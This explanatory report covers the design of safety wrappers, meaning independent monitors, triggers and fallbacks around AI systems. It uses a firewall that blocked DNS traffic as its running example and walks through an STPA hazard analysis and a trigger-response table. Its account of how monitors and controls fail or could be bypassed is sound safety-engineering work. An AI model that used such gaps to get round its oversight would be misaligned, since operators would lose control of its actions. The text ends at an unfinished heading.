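# Designing safety wrappers with domain experts: how operators and AI specialists identify unusual situations and choose responses

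## What is a safety wrapper?

A safety wrapper is a set of independent checks and controls around an AI system. It monitors the system's inputs and outputs, and it can limit, replace or stop the system's actions. Independence matters because it means the AI system is no longer the only thing limiting its own behaviour. Wrappers range from elaborate engineering to a few lines of ordinary code that refuse any drug dose above a fixed maximum. A rule that a named person must approve a certain kind of decision before it takes effect would also count.

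Engineers have long built similar mechanisms, mostly under other names. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026), a paper about updating the software of robots and similar systems, mentions shielding, safety filtering, runtime assurance and the Simplex override architecture. Some mechanisms block or edit an unsafe action before it happens and others only detect the violation afterwards, a distinction the paper repeats from an earlier survey, but a safety wrapper can do both.

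This report takes the word "wrapper" from *Swaddling AI*, a Jisc blog post of 19 April 2022 by Andrew Cormack, chief regulatory adviser at Jisc, which runs the computer network of Britain's universities. Cormack told readers that the post was very much his own interpretation of *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a book chapter by Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology. Dobbe writes instead of constraints and fail-safe mechanisms, and takes much of this from Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of system safety, the branch of engineering that studies how accidents arise from whole systems of machines, people and organisations.

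### Making an outcome unlikely, or forbidding it

Developers can train an AI system to rarely take a harmful action, or they can put a control outside the system that prevents the action or holds it until a person confirms it. Cormack argues that training can never rule out an outcome because it only changes how likely the outcome is.

The reason, according to Dobbe, is that training adjusts a model to score well on an objective that combines many different dangerous situations into one number without spelling any of them out. A better score may mean that bad outputs are rarer, but it does not guarantee that they never occur. The US National Academies' report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) adds that learning methods tend to reach low overall error rates by accepting more mistakes in rare cases, which are often the ones that worry a safety engineer.

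Even a small chance of harm per decision adds up over many decisions. Suppose training has cut the chance of a harmful decision to one in a million, and the system makes a million independent decisions a day. The chance of a day with no harmful decisions is then (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 37 percent. An outside control that checks every decision for that particular harm avoids this problem, as long as the control works and the AI system cannot bypass it.

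Cormack sees benefits in a wrapper even where safety is not at stake. Developers can train for the best statistical reading of the inputs and tolerate some odd, low-probability behaviour if they know the wrapper will catch any harmful part. When the wrapper intervenes, they also learn that something they had considered unlikely has happened.

Others put some weight on the AI component itself. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, contrast outside guards with what they call the "trustworthiness" perspective, in which assurance comes from careful training, fine-tuning and internal guardrails. They lean towards outside guards because they think nobody can currently understand a trained model well enough to vouch for it. But they accept that both are necessary, because a guard may need machine learning too. A guard for a self-driving car,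 for example, has to locate other vehicles, which is difficult without machine learning, so it shares some of the weaknesses of the system it guards.

In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), who study camera-based aircraft landing, make much the same distinction. Traditional safety monitors check a system against properties that domain experts have formalised. This works well where engineers can measure the system's state and name its hazards, but much less well on images.

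A wrapper can forbid only what somebody thought to name and some program can recognise. It can also break. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a paper on AI systems that act in the physical world, lists incomplete coverage, stale information, wrong thresholds and alert overload among the ways monitors fail. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which the safety consultancy wrote for Britain's nuclear regulator, points out that tight limits on an AI system make it easier to monitor but remove some of the benefit of using AI. These problems do not justify relying on training alone. In a plain-language summary of the chapter, Dobbe tells developers to assume that their system will fail, and to show that they know what to do when it does.

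### The firewall and port 53

Cormack's example comes from network security. Data crosses the internet in small packets. The User Datagram Protocol (UDP) is a simple way to send short messages without first setting up a connection. Each message carries port numbers, which indicate the service it belongs to. Port 53 belongs to the Domain Name System (DNS), a distributed database that turns readable names into the numerical addresses computers use (James Madison University, *UDP Socket Programming*). The port number dates from Mockapetris's (1987) standard, *Domain names*. When somebody types a website's name, their computer normally sends a DNS request, and the browser cannot connect until the reply arrives.

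A firewall filters the traffic between a network and the outside world. Cormack recalls that, many years ago, a "smart firewall" classified the traffic on UDP port 53 as an attack on its network. It blocked the traffic, as it was designed to do with attacks. That traffic included the replies to DNS requests, so the internet became unusable for everyone behind the firewall, even though no component had broken. Cormack does not say whether the firewall used machine learning, but this hardly matters for his argument.

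The classification might even have been right. *DNS Amplification Attacks*, an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, describes how attackers send requests to public DNS servers with a forged return address, so that the servers send large replies to the victim's network. The replies are legitimate data from valid servers, which makes the attack extremely difficult to prevent. A network manager therefore can't declare that traffic on port 53 is always harmless, but does know that blocking all of it takes the network down, which is roughly what the attacker wanted. Cormack (2022), in *The future of automated incident response*, suggests that attackers have no need to generate a huge flood if they can trick an automated defender into disconnecting the organisation for them.

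In the April post, he proposes that the wrapper ask a person whether the normal blocking rules should apply to this particular port. In Jisc's *Thinking about automation* (October 2022), he describes a firmer option. Operators can exempt some flows, such as DNS responses, from blocking because any interruption would deny service to the users anyway. An exemption works when nobody is on duty, but it lets a real DNS flood through. Asking a person allows a decision in each case, but it adds a delay and requires someone to be there to answer.

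From the incident Cormack draws what he thinks "may be a common rule": people with expertise in the domain where the AI will operate should design the wrapper. A data scientist might reasonably assume that port 53 is no different from ports 52 or 54, he writes, while a network manager knows its significance immediately. The network manager cannot finish the job alone, though. Once the domain experts have identified the unusual situations, they need to work out with AI experts how to detect them and what to do about them. Cormack suggests some questions for that conversation:

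- Does the AI have confidence levels that could prompt a warning to operators, fuller logging or a change of algorithm?
- Which signals from the AI would let operators see what is going on?
- How will the work get done if people can no longer safely depend on the AI?

He wants answers before deployment. One remembered incident cannot show how often such gaps arise, so his "may be" seems about the right strength.

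### Hazards and constraints

In system safety, a loss is harm to something that people value, such as a life, a vehicle or a company's reputation. A hazard is a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss if conditions outside the system are bad enough. In the *STPA Handbook*, a guide to the hazard-finding method System-Theoretic Process Analysis, John Thomas illustrates the difference with a nuclear power plant. Whether a release of radioactive material kills anyone may depend on the wind and on how near the closest city is. The release is the hazard, and engineers should focus on it because they can control it, whereas they cannot control the wind and may have no say over where the city is.

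In the firewall case, the loss is that people cannot do their jobs. The hazard is that machines behind the firewall get no answers to their DNS requests. Some machines may keep working for a while with addresses they stored earlier, so the loss may not be immediate. The block on port 53 causes the hazard here, but a crashed DNS server would cause it too.

A safety constraint is a condition that must hold to avoid the hazard. The handbook's examples include keeping aircraft a minimum distance apart and keeping the pressure in deep-water wells below a safe level. For the network, the constraint might be that replies to DNS requests from inside it must get through.

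Besides code, Dobbe counts physical design, regulation, workplace culture and rules about how people may use a system as constraints. He discusses the 2016 crash in Florida in which a Tesla on Autopilot failed to brake for a truck crossing the highway, killing the driver. Investigators found that the system was not designed to identify the crossing truck and could not do so. Dobbe sees two possible repairs. The manufacturer could make such predictable scenarios detectable, or it could leave the model unchanged and restrict the vision system to situations where its errors cannot create a hazard.

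### What a controller needs

Dobbe treats an AI system as a controller, something that acts, possibly together with people, to keep a process within bounds. A controller needs a goal, a means of action, a way to observe the process and a model of it. He does not discuss firewalls, but these conditions fit this one closely.

The goal covers both the controller's objectives and the safety constraints it must enforce. The firewall's objective was to stop hostile traffic. Judging by what happened, nobody had added the constraint that DNS lookups must keep working.

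To meet the action condition, a controller must be able to change what the process does. The firewall met it because it could block traffic. Cormack mentions throttling and redirecting traffic as gentler alternatives, which might have done less damage. The wrapper must meet this condition too. If it can only send an email after the block is in place, it cannot keep the network running.

Observability means that the controller can find out the system's state through measurement and feedback. A count of packets on port 53 does not show whether users can still look up names. A better check would pair replies with requests. According to CISA, the main indicator of an amplification attack is a reply with no matching request, so this check could help separate the flood from the answers users are waiting for. A sudden rise in unanswered requests would show that the block was doing harm.

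Finally, the controller must be, or contain, a model of the process. The firewall apparently treated port 53 like any other port, although almost everything else in the network depended on it. According to Leveson, accidents often happen when the controller's model does not match the process. Dobbe adds that a human controller also needs a model of how the AI behaves. A network manager who does not know that the firewall can block a port on its own will lose time looking for the fault elsewhere.

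Dobbe's own example is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud after using a risk classification system. His diagnosis uses all four conditions. The system informed decisions about families (action) using illegitimate inputs (observability), did not account for how those decisions would affect them (model), and had no safeguards (goal).

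### Triggers and responses

A trigger is a detectable condition that makes the wrapper act, and a response is what the wrapper then does. For the firewall, the trigger could be any proposed rule that would block port 53. This is among the easiest triggers to detect, because ordinary code can read a port number without error.

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* asks designers to write down several things for each condition they monitor: the assumption or constraint at stake, the signal and how often it updates, the threshold, the response and its deadline, and who has the authority to resolve the event. Most of this is quick to fill in for port 53. The constraint is that DNS replies get through, the signal is each new blocking rule, the threshold is any rule that covers the port, and the authority is the network manager on duty. The deadline is harder to set because a real flood may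 be doing damage while the wrapper waits. Someone has to decide in advance what happens if the network manager does not answer.

A wrapper has four main responses. It can log more, recording extra detail for later review while the AI carries on. It can escalate, passing the decision to a person before the AI's action takes effect. It can switch algorithm, handing the task to a program that is simpler or easier to explain. Or it can trigger manual fallback, in which people run the process without the AI.

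### Confidence scores

Many AI models produce a confidence score with each output, usually between 0 and 1, to indicate how likely the output is to be right. The score is easy to use as a trigger because software can instantly compare it with a threshold. A score is calibrated if it matches how often the model is right. The National Academies explain that, among all the cases where a calibrated model gives 0.99, the answer must be right 99 percent of the time. Many models are poorly calibrated. Dario and colleagues note that neural networks are often overconfident when they are wrong, and Adelard advises treating the scores as approximations at best and never as probabilities. The score also usually comes from the component it is meant to check, so it is a poor substitute for an independent control.

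Even perfect calibration would not have saved the network in Cormack's story. A score of 0.99 for "this traffic is hostile" can be accurate, but it doesn't measure how blocking port 53 at the firewall affects everyone else. Someone who knows the network has to provide that information.

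## Why should operators and machine learning engineers design it together?

Operators know which events matter and how people really do the work, and engineers know how a trained model goes wrong, so if either group writes the wrapper alone, it is likely to miss hazards that the other could have pointed out. Most of the evidence comes from accident investigations and interviews, and some of it is weaker than advocates of joint design suggest.

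### Frequency and severity

The National Academies define safety risk as a function of how often harm occurs and how severe it is. Engineers can often estimate frequency from data. Severity is harder to estimate because records do not usually include how much harm an event caused. Standard training does not account for severity, since it minimises the average error over all examples.

Suppose a hospital tests two prescription-checking models on 100,000 past cases, of which only 100 involve a drug that can kill at a slight overdose. Model A gets all 100 of these wrong and makes 500 mistakes on the ordinary prescriptions. Model B makes no mistakes on the dangerous drug and 1,000 on the ordinary prescriptions. Model A has the lower error rate, at 0.6 percent against 1 percent. But if a pharmacist judges that one mistake with the dangerous drug is as bad as 1,000 ordinary mistakes, the total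 harm is 500 + (100 × 1,000) = 100,500 for Model A and 1,000 for Model B, which makes Model B about 100 times better. The engineers need the pharmacist's judgment for this comparison because they could not work out the relative harm by counting prescriptions.

Engineers can use such a figure once they have it. The National Academies point to cost-sensitive learning, which penalises some mistakes more heavily than others during training. They also want public test data to include how severe the harm could be in each scenario, but someone still has to supply those severities.

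Engineers sometimes try to infer them from records. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), an article on what AI developers could learn from past disasters, describes a well-known failure of this kind. The developers of an American healthcare model used patients' past costs as a stand-in for how ill they were. Black patients spend far less on care than others with equivalent conditions, so the model systematically underestimated their needs. The developers had been worried about bias but still missed this. A nurse who knew those patients might have objected to using costs this way.

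### From the expert to the programmer

Nancy Leveson, on whom Dobbe draws, describes in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) how design changed when software replaced purpose-built machines. An autopilot expert now decides how the autopilot should behave and tells a software engineer, who works out the detailed design but is not an expert on autopilots. Leveson considers this extra communication step the source of the most serious problems with software. A program may meet its written requirements exactly and still be dangerous because the requirements are wrong or incomplete.

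One of her examples is an accident at a chemical reactor. Nobody had told the software engineers that the water valve must open before the catalyst valve, and they apparently thought the order did not matter. Another is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. Its requirements did not mention that sensors in the landing legs could give false signals, or that the software should ignore those sensors until the craft was within forty metres of the surface.

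Leveson uses Jaffe's strict definition of completeness, under which requirements are complete if they distinguish the desired program from any undesired program that somebody might write. The reactor's requirements were incomplete because they allowed the valves to be opened in either order, and only one order was safe.

Leveson cites Lutz, who examined 387 software errors that engineers found while testing the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. The safety-related errors arose most often from gaps between the documented requirements and what the system needed, or from misunderstandings about how the software connected to the rest of the system. In a 2020 column in Communications of the ACM, Leveson writes that she had seen hundreds of software-related accidents over 40 years, and none involved faulty coding of correct, complete and safe requirements. Testing could not have caught the flaws in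 the requirements, because it only checks whether a program meets them.

This last claim is less informative than it sounds, because after almost any accident an investigator can think of a requirement that would have prevented it. Lutz's count is better evidence, but it covers only errors that testers caught before launch on two spacecraft. The reactor is perhaps the most persuasive case, since one sentence from a chemical engineer would have prevented the accident.

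Machine learning makes this communication harder. According to the National Academies, a learned component's specification is its set of training examples, which is always incomplete. The expert's knowledge therefore has to reach the model through the choice of data, and developers often use data that a business collected for other reasons. Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, argues that general-purpose models make communication harder still, because companies build products on a model whose programmers never meet the people who understand the work. A wrapper at least lets the domain expert add an ordinary written rule, such as "water before catalyst".

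Leveson writes that mixed teams help when the programmer has misunderstood what the expert wanted. But the most serious problems arise when nobody understands what the software should or should not do. In those cases, the team also needs a method for finding out.

### Written and actual procedures

An engineer who cannot meet the operators takes a risk by relying on their manual. Leveson reports in *Engineering a Safer World* that operators almost never follow written procedures exactly. Researchers have repeatedly found operators departing from procedures even in nuclear power plants, and the departures look quite rational given the workload and the time available.

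Leveson explains this by the different pictures that designers and operators have of the same plant. Designers form theirs before the plant is built, so they work with ideals and averages. For example, they may know a valve's average closing time, but real valves vary around it. Operators work with the plant as it was built and as it ages, and they keep correcting their picture. The manual is based on the designers' picture, and updates to it always lag behind. A wrapper that treated a valve as stuck once it passed the average closing time would raise a false alarm in roughly half of normal closings, but an operator who had worked with the valve would know how long to wait.

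Following the manual can make things worse. In 1979 the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania suffered a partial meltdown, and Leveson lists following the utility's procedures as one of the operators' major mistakes. Dobbe notes that operators sometimes change a procedure because they have learned from experience, which designers typically lack, how to make the system safer.

But operators' habits can hide hazards too. Kroll and colleagues cite Diane Vaughan's study of the 1986 space shuttle Challenger explosion. Vaughan used "normalization of deviance" to describe how organisations come to accept a degraded state as normal when it has no immediate visible consequences. An operator who has silenced the same alarm for years without harm may sincerely call it a nuisance, and a wrapper built on that advice would silence it permanently.

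Leveson also disputes the view that frontline workers will always know enough to make safe decisions, and contrasts two aborted landings to show why. On an aircraft carrier, even the lowest-ranking sailor can call off a landing. This is almost always safe, because there is little other traffic and the plane can go around again. At a busy city airport, a pilot who aborted a landing came too close to another plane taking off from a crossing runway. The pilot had good reason to abort but could not see the whole system.

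The objection is sound, but it mainly counts against letting operators write the wrapper alone. An engineer with only the manual would not know that the workarounds existed. A mixed group can check each one by asking the operator what it achieves, searching the logs for occasions when it nearly caused harm, and inviting somebody who knows the neighbouring systems.

### What engineers know

Operators are used to human mistakes, and models make different ones. The National Academies describe a system for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background as evidence of a bear. Few people would expect such a system to fail on a sharp picture of a dog in the snow, though most would expect it to do badly on blurred pictures. It might also be confident in its wrong answer. Engineers know to look for these shortcuts, for instance by changing the background and checking whether the answer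 changes.

They also know that a model can get worse when its surroundings change. A medical imaging system trained at a university hospital may make more errors at a hospital that treats mainly military veterans or people from rural areas, because cases that were rare in training are common there. Staff at the second hospital know how their patients differ, but they may not realise that this affects the model's accuracy.

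They might also assume that the model will detect when a case is unlike its training data. Engineers can add a novelty detector, a program meant to raise an alarm on unfamiliar inputs, but it can miss some of them. A network learns only the features its training task requires. A network that learned to sort vehicles by shape alone may not represent colour, so a detector that relies on the network's internal representation would miss a vehicle that was new only in its colour.

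Shared failure is also easy to overlook. When a doctor asks a colleague for a second opinion, the colleague will probably make different mistakes. If three reviewers each miss one dangerous case in 100, and their mistakes are independent, all three will miss the same case only once in a million. Three copies of one model, given the same input, will tend to miss the same cases, so the chance that all three miss a dangerous case stays near one in 100. The copies may also be running at many sites at once. Kroll and colleagues mention a faulty data update to a popular security tool that stopped a large fraction of the world's computers, disrupting transport and financial markets. That failure did not involve an AI model, but a flaw in a widely copied model could cause similarly widespread disruption. A manual fallback that relies on borrowing staff from the next hospital will not work if that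 hospital has just lost the same model.

### Average cases and worst cases

Machine learning researchers and safety engineers also have very different habits, and the National Academies' 2025 report tries to bring them together. In *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings*, Frueh (2025) quotes several members of the committee behind the report. Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University said that machine learning has generally focused on average accuracy, while safety engineers worry about the worst case. George Pappas of the University of Pennsylvania, who chaired the committee, said that machine learning researchers may be happy with 95 or 97 percent accuracy, whereas a safety-critical system should have an error rate of about 10⁻⁹. That rate, one error in a billion, is 30 to 50 million times lower than three to five in a hundred.

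Pappas also said that safety engineers restrict where a system may operate until they can make it safe there, while machine learning researchers try to build a model that works everywhere. According to the National Academies, machine learning researchers usually assume that somebody has already collected the data, while safety engineering requires specifying what to collect. The committee concludes that safe integration needs a new engineering discipline drawing on both fields.

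This comparison helps to explain why members of a mixed group may misunderstand each other. One person may hear "97 percent accurate" as success, and another as a reason to stop the project. But the comparison is between two kinds of engineer, and a nurse or network manager may be neither, so it supports only part of the case for joint design. The committee also sees value in teams working separately. It wants an independent team to do the checking, and suggests that several teams each write their own requirements, because agreement between them is a sign that the requirements are right. Agreement within one joint group is weaker evidence, since its members may have persuaded each other.

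### The hotline workers

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let researchers see whether frontline workers know things that a model misses. In August 2016 the county introduced a risk tool at its child maltreatment hotline, where call workers decide which reports to send for investigation. The tool showed a score from 1 to 20, based on the predicted chance that a child would be removed from home or reported again. If the predicted risk of removal was high enough, the tool labelled an investigation "mandatory", and the worker needed a supervisor's approval to close the case without investigation.

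The county later found that the tool had been miscalculating some of its inputs. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores the workers had seen and the decisions they had made. They analysed 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017, leaving out cases where the workers had no discretion.

With the tool, the workers continued to send about 45 percent of reports for investigation, but their choices followed the risk scores more closely than before. They still used their own judgment, sending 66 percent of all "mandatory" cases for investigation but only 57 percent of those mislabeled as mandatory. They were better at catching scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they sent on almost 60 percent of those whose true score was higher, against about 30 percent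 of the rest. Investigators then opened a child welfare case for more than half of the underestimated reports they looked into, compared with 15 percent of the others, which suggests that the workers had noticed real risks that the scores had missed.

These results are encouraging but limited. Workers still investigated most of the cases that the tool had wrongly labelled mandatory. The "true" score is what the model would have produced with correct inputs, so the study measures how well people caught errors caused by faulty data, not errors the model makes with correct inputs. It is also a retrospective study of one county. De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that the workers could hear the call and look up the original records, and that they had learned to make these decisions before the tool arrived. They wonder whether people hired afterwards would do as well.

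More recently, however, Kroll and colleagues have argued that human backups are generally ineffective, because people who are not in active control become complacent and lose track of the situation. They cite the 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a woman in Arizona while a safety driver sat behind the wheel. They base their argument on accidents and older research, not on a new measurement of how often people override. Their argument is compatible with the hotline study, since the call workers decided every case themselves while the safety driver only had to watch. For wrapper design, the hotline result is a reason to ask call workers what they noticed, and to keep their independent sources of information when introducing a new system.

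### How the two groups misunderstand each other

Interview studies suggest that conversations between developers and domain experts often start badly. In *The Hardness of Achieving Impact in AI for Social Impact Research* (2025), one researcher described partner organisations that know nothing about what AI could do, "so they don't know what to ask for". The researcher knew too little about the partners' field to suggest anything. Another found partners both deeply sceptical of AI and hopeful that it could do great things for them.

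Such trouble is also common in commercial teams. A 2022 study by Nahar and colleagues, summarised in *Exploring CoCo Challenges in ML Engineering Teams* (2026), drew on 45 interviews across 28 organisations and sorted the difficulties into communication, documentation, engineering and process. The 2026 paper examined the semiconductor industry and again found communication gaps and unclear requirements. Strict data rules, long production cycles and tightly linked physical processes made these problems harder to handle.

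One remedy is for the engineer to repeat the requirement back to the expert who gave it. A practitioner interviewed for *Exploring Human-in-the-Loop Themes in AI Application Development* (2026) compared the early stage of a project to an interview: "We have to ask them, create a requirement, and then confirm." For a wrapper, confirming matters most because it lets the expert spot what the engineer left out.

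Who counts as the expert also matters. *Designing Culturally Aligned AI Systems For Social Good in Non-Western Contexts* (2025), which draws on interviews with ten AI developers and seven domain experts, defines domain experts as practitioners who work closely with field staff, users and developers. They can relay information well between these groups, but they may not do the daily work themselves. If they speak for the operators, Leveson's extra communication step remains, but it is now between the operators and the domain experts.

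Employers seem to have noticed the problem. *The Human Side of ML Engineering* (2026), a study of machine learning job adverts, found that of the adverts mentioning collaboration, 60.3 percent listed work across different functions, and the partners named included domain experts. Of the adverts that mentioned communication, fewer than half specified with whom, and only 18.6 percent listed written communication. A wrapper's designers will need written communication if anyone is to maintain it later. Adverts show only what employers say they want, and none of these studies measured whether closer collaboration prevented accidents.

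### Consultation as a formality

An organisation can also consult operators and then build what it had already planned. Kroll and colleagues describe a similar problem with official critics. In experiments on team decisions, appointing a devil's advocate had limited effects when the dissent was not authentic or the others saw it as a procedural exercise. A critic without independence, information, protection or influence may provide only the appearance of scrutiny. The Challenger launch went ahead even though a few engineers had repeatedly warned about the cold.

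A token consultation may be worse than none. In an example from Kroll and colleagues, a medical chatbot recommends a harmful combination of drugs, and the hospital blames the nurse who was supposed to catch the error. If the nurse had also attended a design meeting, the hospital could say she had approved the safeguards.

Decision rights might prevent this, but good intentions will not. According to Kroll and colleagues, the outcome depends on whether an organisation has agreed beforehand to treat a concern as decisive or argues the matter afresh each time. Dobbe cites the safety researcher Sidney Dekker's advice on handling incidents, which is to settle both who takes part and who chooses the participants, so that managers do not simply pick people likely to agree. The same advice would suit design meetings. For a wrapper, this could mean that the system does not go live until a named operator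 has accepted the response to each hazard, and that the minutes record every objection and the reason for overruling it. If an operator has never managed to change a design under such rules, their involvement is probably only symbolic.

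## How does a mixed group find the hazards?

Hazards that nobody has noticed rarely come up in ordinary conversation, so a mixed group needs a set order of questions. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Leveson developed, provides one. The group starts with the losses it wants to prevent and works back to the hazards that could lead to them. Then it asks how each action the system can take could cause a hazard.

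STPA is meant to catch accidents in which every part works as designed. The *STPA Handbook* gives an example in which rental cars brought Washington state's car ferries to a standstill. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. The ferries' motion triggered the device, and the cars were stuck on board until enough tow trucks arrived. A ferry worker and the device's designer could have quickly predicted this together, but neither had much reason to think of it alone.

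### The session

Leveson and her co-author John Thomas recommend a small team with different kinds of expertise, such as software, operations and maintenance. A facilitator who knows STPA leads the team, because the people who know the system best usually don't know the method. For an automated firewall, the team might be the network manager who would take over from it, the engineer who trained its model, and someone from the help desk, who hears first when something stops working.

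Designers can become defensive and may argue that a danger is impossible or that they have already dealt with it. Leveson and Thomas like to include testers, who rarely assume that a design is correct, and advise starting the hazard analysis before the design is finished, when people have less to defend.

In one industrial project, eight people from engineering, operations and maintenance analysed a new automated manufacturing process over three weeks. The facilitator was a master's student who knew STPA but little about the process, and nobody else on the team had used STPA before. The whole group met only twice, for less than three hours each time. At the first meeting they learned the method, agreed on losses and hazards, and sketched the system. At the second they checked the findings and discussed remedies. In between, the facilitator met the experts one at a time or in small groups.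 The project took about 300 person-hours, of which the two joint meetings took at most 48. Meeting separately is convenient for busy people, but the facilitator has to notice when two experts give conflicting answers.

Training takes longer than the meetings. In *STPA Introduction*, Thomas (2024) contrasts an introduction of under 5.5 hours, which leads to superficial analysis, with about 40 hours of hands-on instruction for people who want to be proficient. Few network managers will spend a week on this, so borrowing a trained facilitator makes more sense. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) recommends that AI companies start with a pilot of one or two people studying a single threat. Someone who already works in system safety could learn enough within a few weeks.

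### Step one: losses, hazards and constraints

Suppose a university plans to install a firewall in which a trained model labels traffic as harmless or hostile and then writes its own blocking rules. The facilitator asks who depends on the network and what they could lose. The network manager starts with the obvious losses, which are that people cannot work or study and that attackers steal data. The manager then surprises the engineer by pointing out that the campus telephones run over the same network, including the ones people would use to call an ambulance, so someone could die because of a wrong block. At this point the engineer mainly asks how much worse a wrong block is than a missed attack, so that training can reflect the difference.

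The group then writes down the hazards:

- Devices on campus cannot reach a service they need.
- Hostile traffic reaches machines on campus.
- Network staff cannot change what the firewall is doing.

Leveson and Thomas suggest listing no more than about seven to ten hazards, because gaps are hard to spot in a long list. "The model misclassifies traffic" does not belong on the list, since it is only one possible cause of a hazard. They also warn against the word "unsafe", because a statement like "The firewall behaves unsafely" doesn't specify what to check.

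The group can restate each hazard as a safety constraint that rules it out, such as "devices on campus must be able to reach the services they need". A second constraint applies if the first fails: somebody must find out that devices have lost a service and restore it within five minutes. It is too early to write "install a second DNS server", because naming a solution now may stop the group from thinking of a better one.

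If there are too many hazards to analyse, the group can rank them by how likely an accident is and how much harm it would do. According to *Safety*, a chapter of a textbook on building software with machine learning, rough categories such as "unlikely" and "very severe" are usually enough.

### Step two: who controls what

Next the group draws the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system. Down arrows show control actions and up arrows show feedback. Here, the network manager can approve a rule, remove one or switch the automation off. The firewall is below the manager and can block, slow or allow traffic. The traffic is at the bottom.

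To find missing feedback, the group asks what information each controller needs to meet its responsibilities. In Leveson and Thomas's example, an aircraft's brake controller must pulse the brakes when the plane skids, so it needs the wheel speeds to detect skidding. Similarly, a firewall that must lift harmful blocks needs a way to detect harm to users, such as a count of unanswered DNS requests. The engineer checks the design and finds that the model will receive only addresses and packet counts.

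The network manager notices a different problem with how staff will reach the firewall's control page, which the engineer had not asked about. Staff will type the page's name, and their computers will need DNS to find it. If the firewall blocks DNS, the manager may be unable to open the page and remove the block.

The group can move on once the diagram shows one controller, one action and one controlled process, and will find the gaps in later steps.

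### Step three: how an action can be unsafe

The group now looks for unsafe control actions, meaning actions that would lead to a hazard in some particular circumstances. The handbook lists four possibilities: the controller fails to act, acts when it should not, acts at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or acts for too long or too short a time. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, split the same ground into six, which makes a convenient checklist. For the action "block traffic", the group might get this far:

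| Way of going wrong | Example | Who would probably raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | The firewall does not block a campus machine that is sending stolen files to an attacker. | The engineer, whose training data contain few thefts |
| Incorrect | The firewall blocks DNS replies that campus machines have asked for. | The network manager |
| Mistimed | The firewall blocks a flood ten minutes after it starts, when the web server has already crashed. | The engineer, who knows that the model examines traffic in ten-minute batches |
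| Out of order | The firewall blocks the main DNS server before it opens the route to the backup. | The network manager |
| Prolonged | The firewall keeps blocking an attacker's old address after an internet provider has given that address to a student's home. | The network manager |
| Stopped early | The firewall lifts a block during a pause in the attack. | The engineer, who knows that rules expire after an hour |

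Every entry has to include the circumstances that make the action dangerous. "The firewall blocks traffic" is not a useful entry, because firewalls are meant to block traffic. Leveson and Thomas point out that if an action were dangerous in all circumstances, the engineers would never have included it in the design.

The group should consider every combination, though it can mark the ones that make no sense as not applicable. Otherwise, a group that had just discussed the port 53 failure, which belongs in the second row, might stop there and never reach the expired rule in the last row.

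### Step four: how it could happen

In the last step, the group works out loss scenarios, which explain how each unsafe action could happen. Some scenarios explain why a controller would choose the wrong action. In the case of the blocked DNS replies, the engineer mentions that the training traffic was recorded between June and August. The network manager says that 8,000 students arrive in the last week of September and connect their laptops on the same morning. Neither fact is alarming by itself, but together they mean that DNS traffic will be several times higher than anything in the training data, and the model may mistake it for a flood and block the replies.

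In other scenarios, somebody takes the right action and it has no effect. The network manager removes a bad block, but the firewall rechecks its rules every minute, gets the same result and puts the block back. The engineer knew about the recheck, but it never caused trouble in testing because nobody removed a rule by hand.

A trained model makes this step harder because nobody can read its reasons from its parameters. In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) therefore rely partly on experiments. They trained a simulated drone to deliver packages in a forest and divided the flight into three phases: takeoff and navigation, avoiding obstacles, and landing. Their method tests each phase separately under disturbances such as sensor noise, delayed controls and winds of up to 40 miles per hour. In this method, domain experts help choose the phases because they know how the task naturally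 divides. A network manager could likewise name an ordinary weekday, arrivals week and a maintenance night as phases, and the engineer could replay recorded traffic from each. Senczyszyn and colleagues acknowledge that such tests cannot guarantee that the model is safe in conditions nobody tried.

### The trigger-response table

The group then turns each scenario it takes seriously into a row of a trigger-response table. Four rows for the imaginary university might look like this, with illustrative times and limits:

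| Situation | Visible evidence | Consequence | Time available | Response | Person responsible | Condition for returning to normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The firewall wants to block DNS replies. | A proposed rule covers port 53. | Most online services stop working across campus. | 2 minutes | Hold the rule and ask the network manager. If nobody answers, slow the traffic down without blocking it. | Network manager on duty | The manager has decided, and fewer than 1 percent of DNS requests go unanswered. |
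| Students arrive for the new year. | The date, and twice the usual number of new devices | The model mistakes new students for an attack. | Several weeks' notice | Switch to a short list of fixed rules. | Engineer | The model has passed a test on this week's traffic. |
| The firewall restores a block that a person removed. | The same rule reappears within an hour of its removal. | Staff lose control of the network during an outage. | None | Turn off automatic blocking and write rules by hand. | Network manager on duty | The engineer has found the cause and shown that the repair works. |
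| A campus machine sends out a lot of data at night. | More than 50 gigabytes go to an unfamiliar address. | A thief is taking research data, or a laboratory is making a backup. | 10 minutes | Record full details and telephone the security officer. | Security officer on call | The laboratory confirms the backup, or a technician has cleaned the machine. |

The engineer can say which evidence software can collect, and the network manager can say what would happen to users and how soon. They have to choose the response together, and the right choice depends on factors such as staffing and the quality of the fallback. The last column, the condition for switching the model back on, is easy to forget. Without an agreed condition, staff may leave the firewall on fixed rules for months or restore the model as soon as users stop calling.

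The third row would be difficult for either person to write alone because it combines the engineer's knowledge that the firewall reviews its rules with the network manager's experience of struggling to take control from a machine during an outage.

### Two older methods

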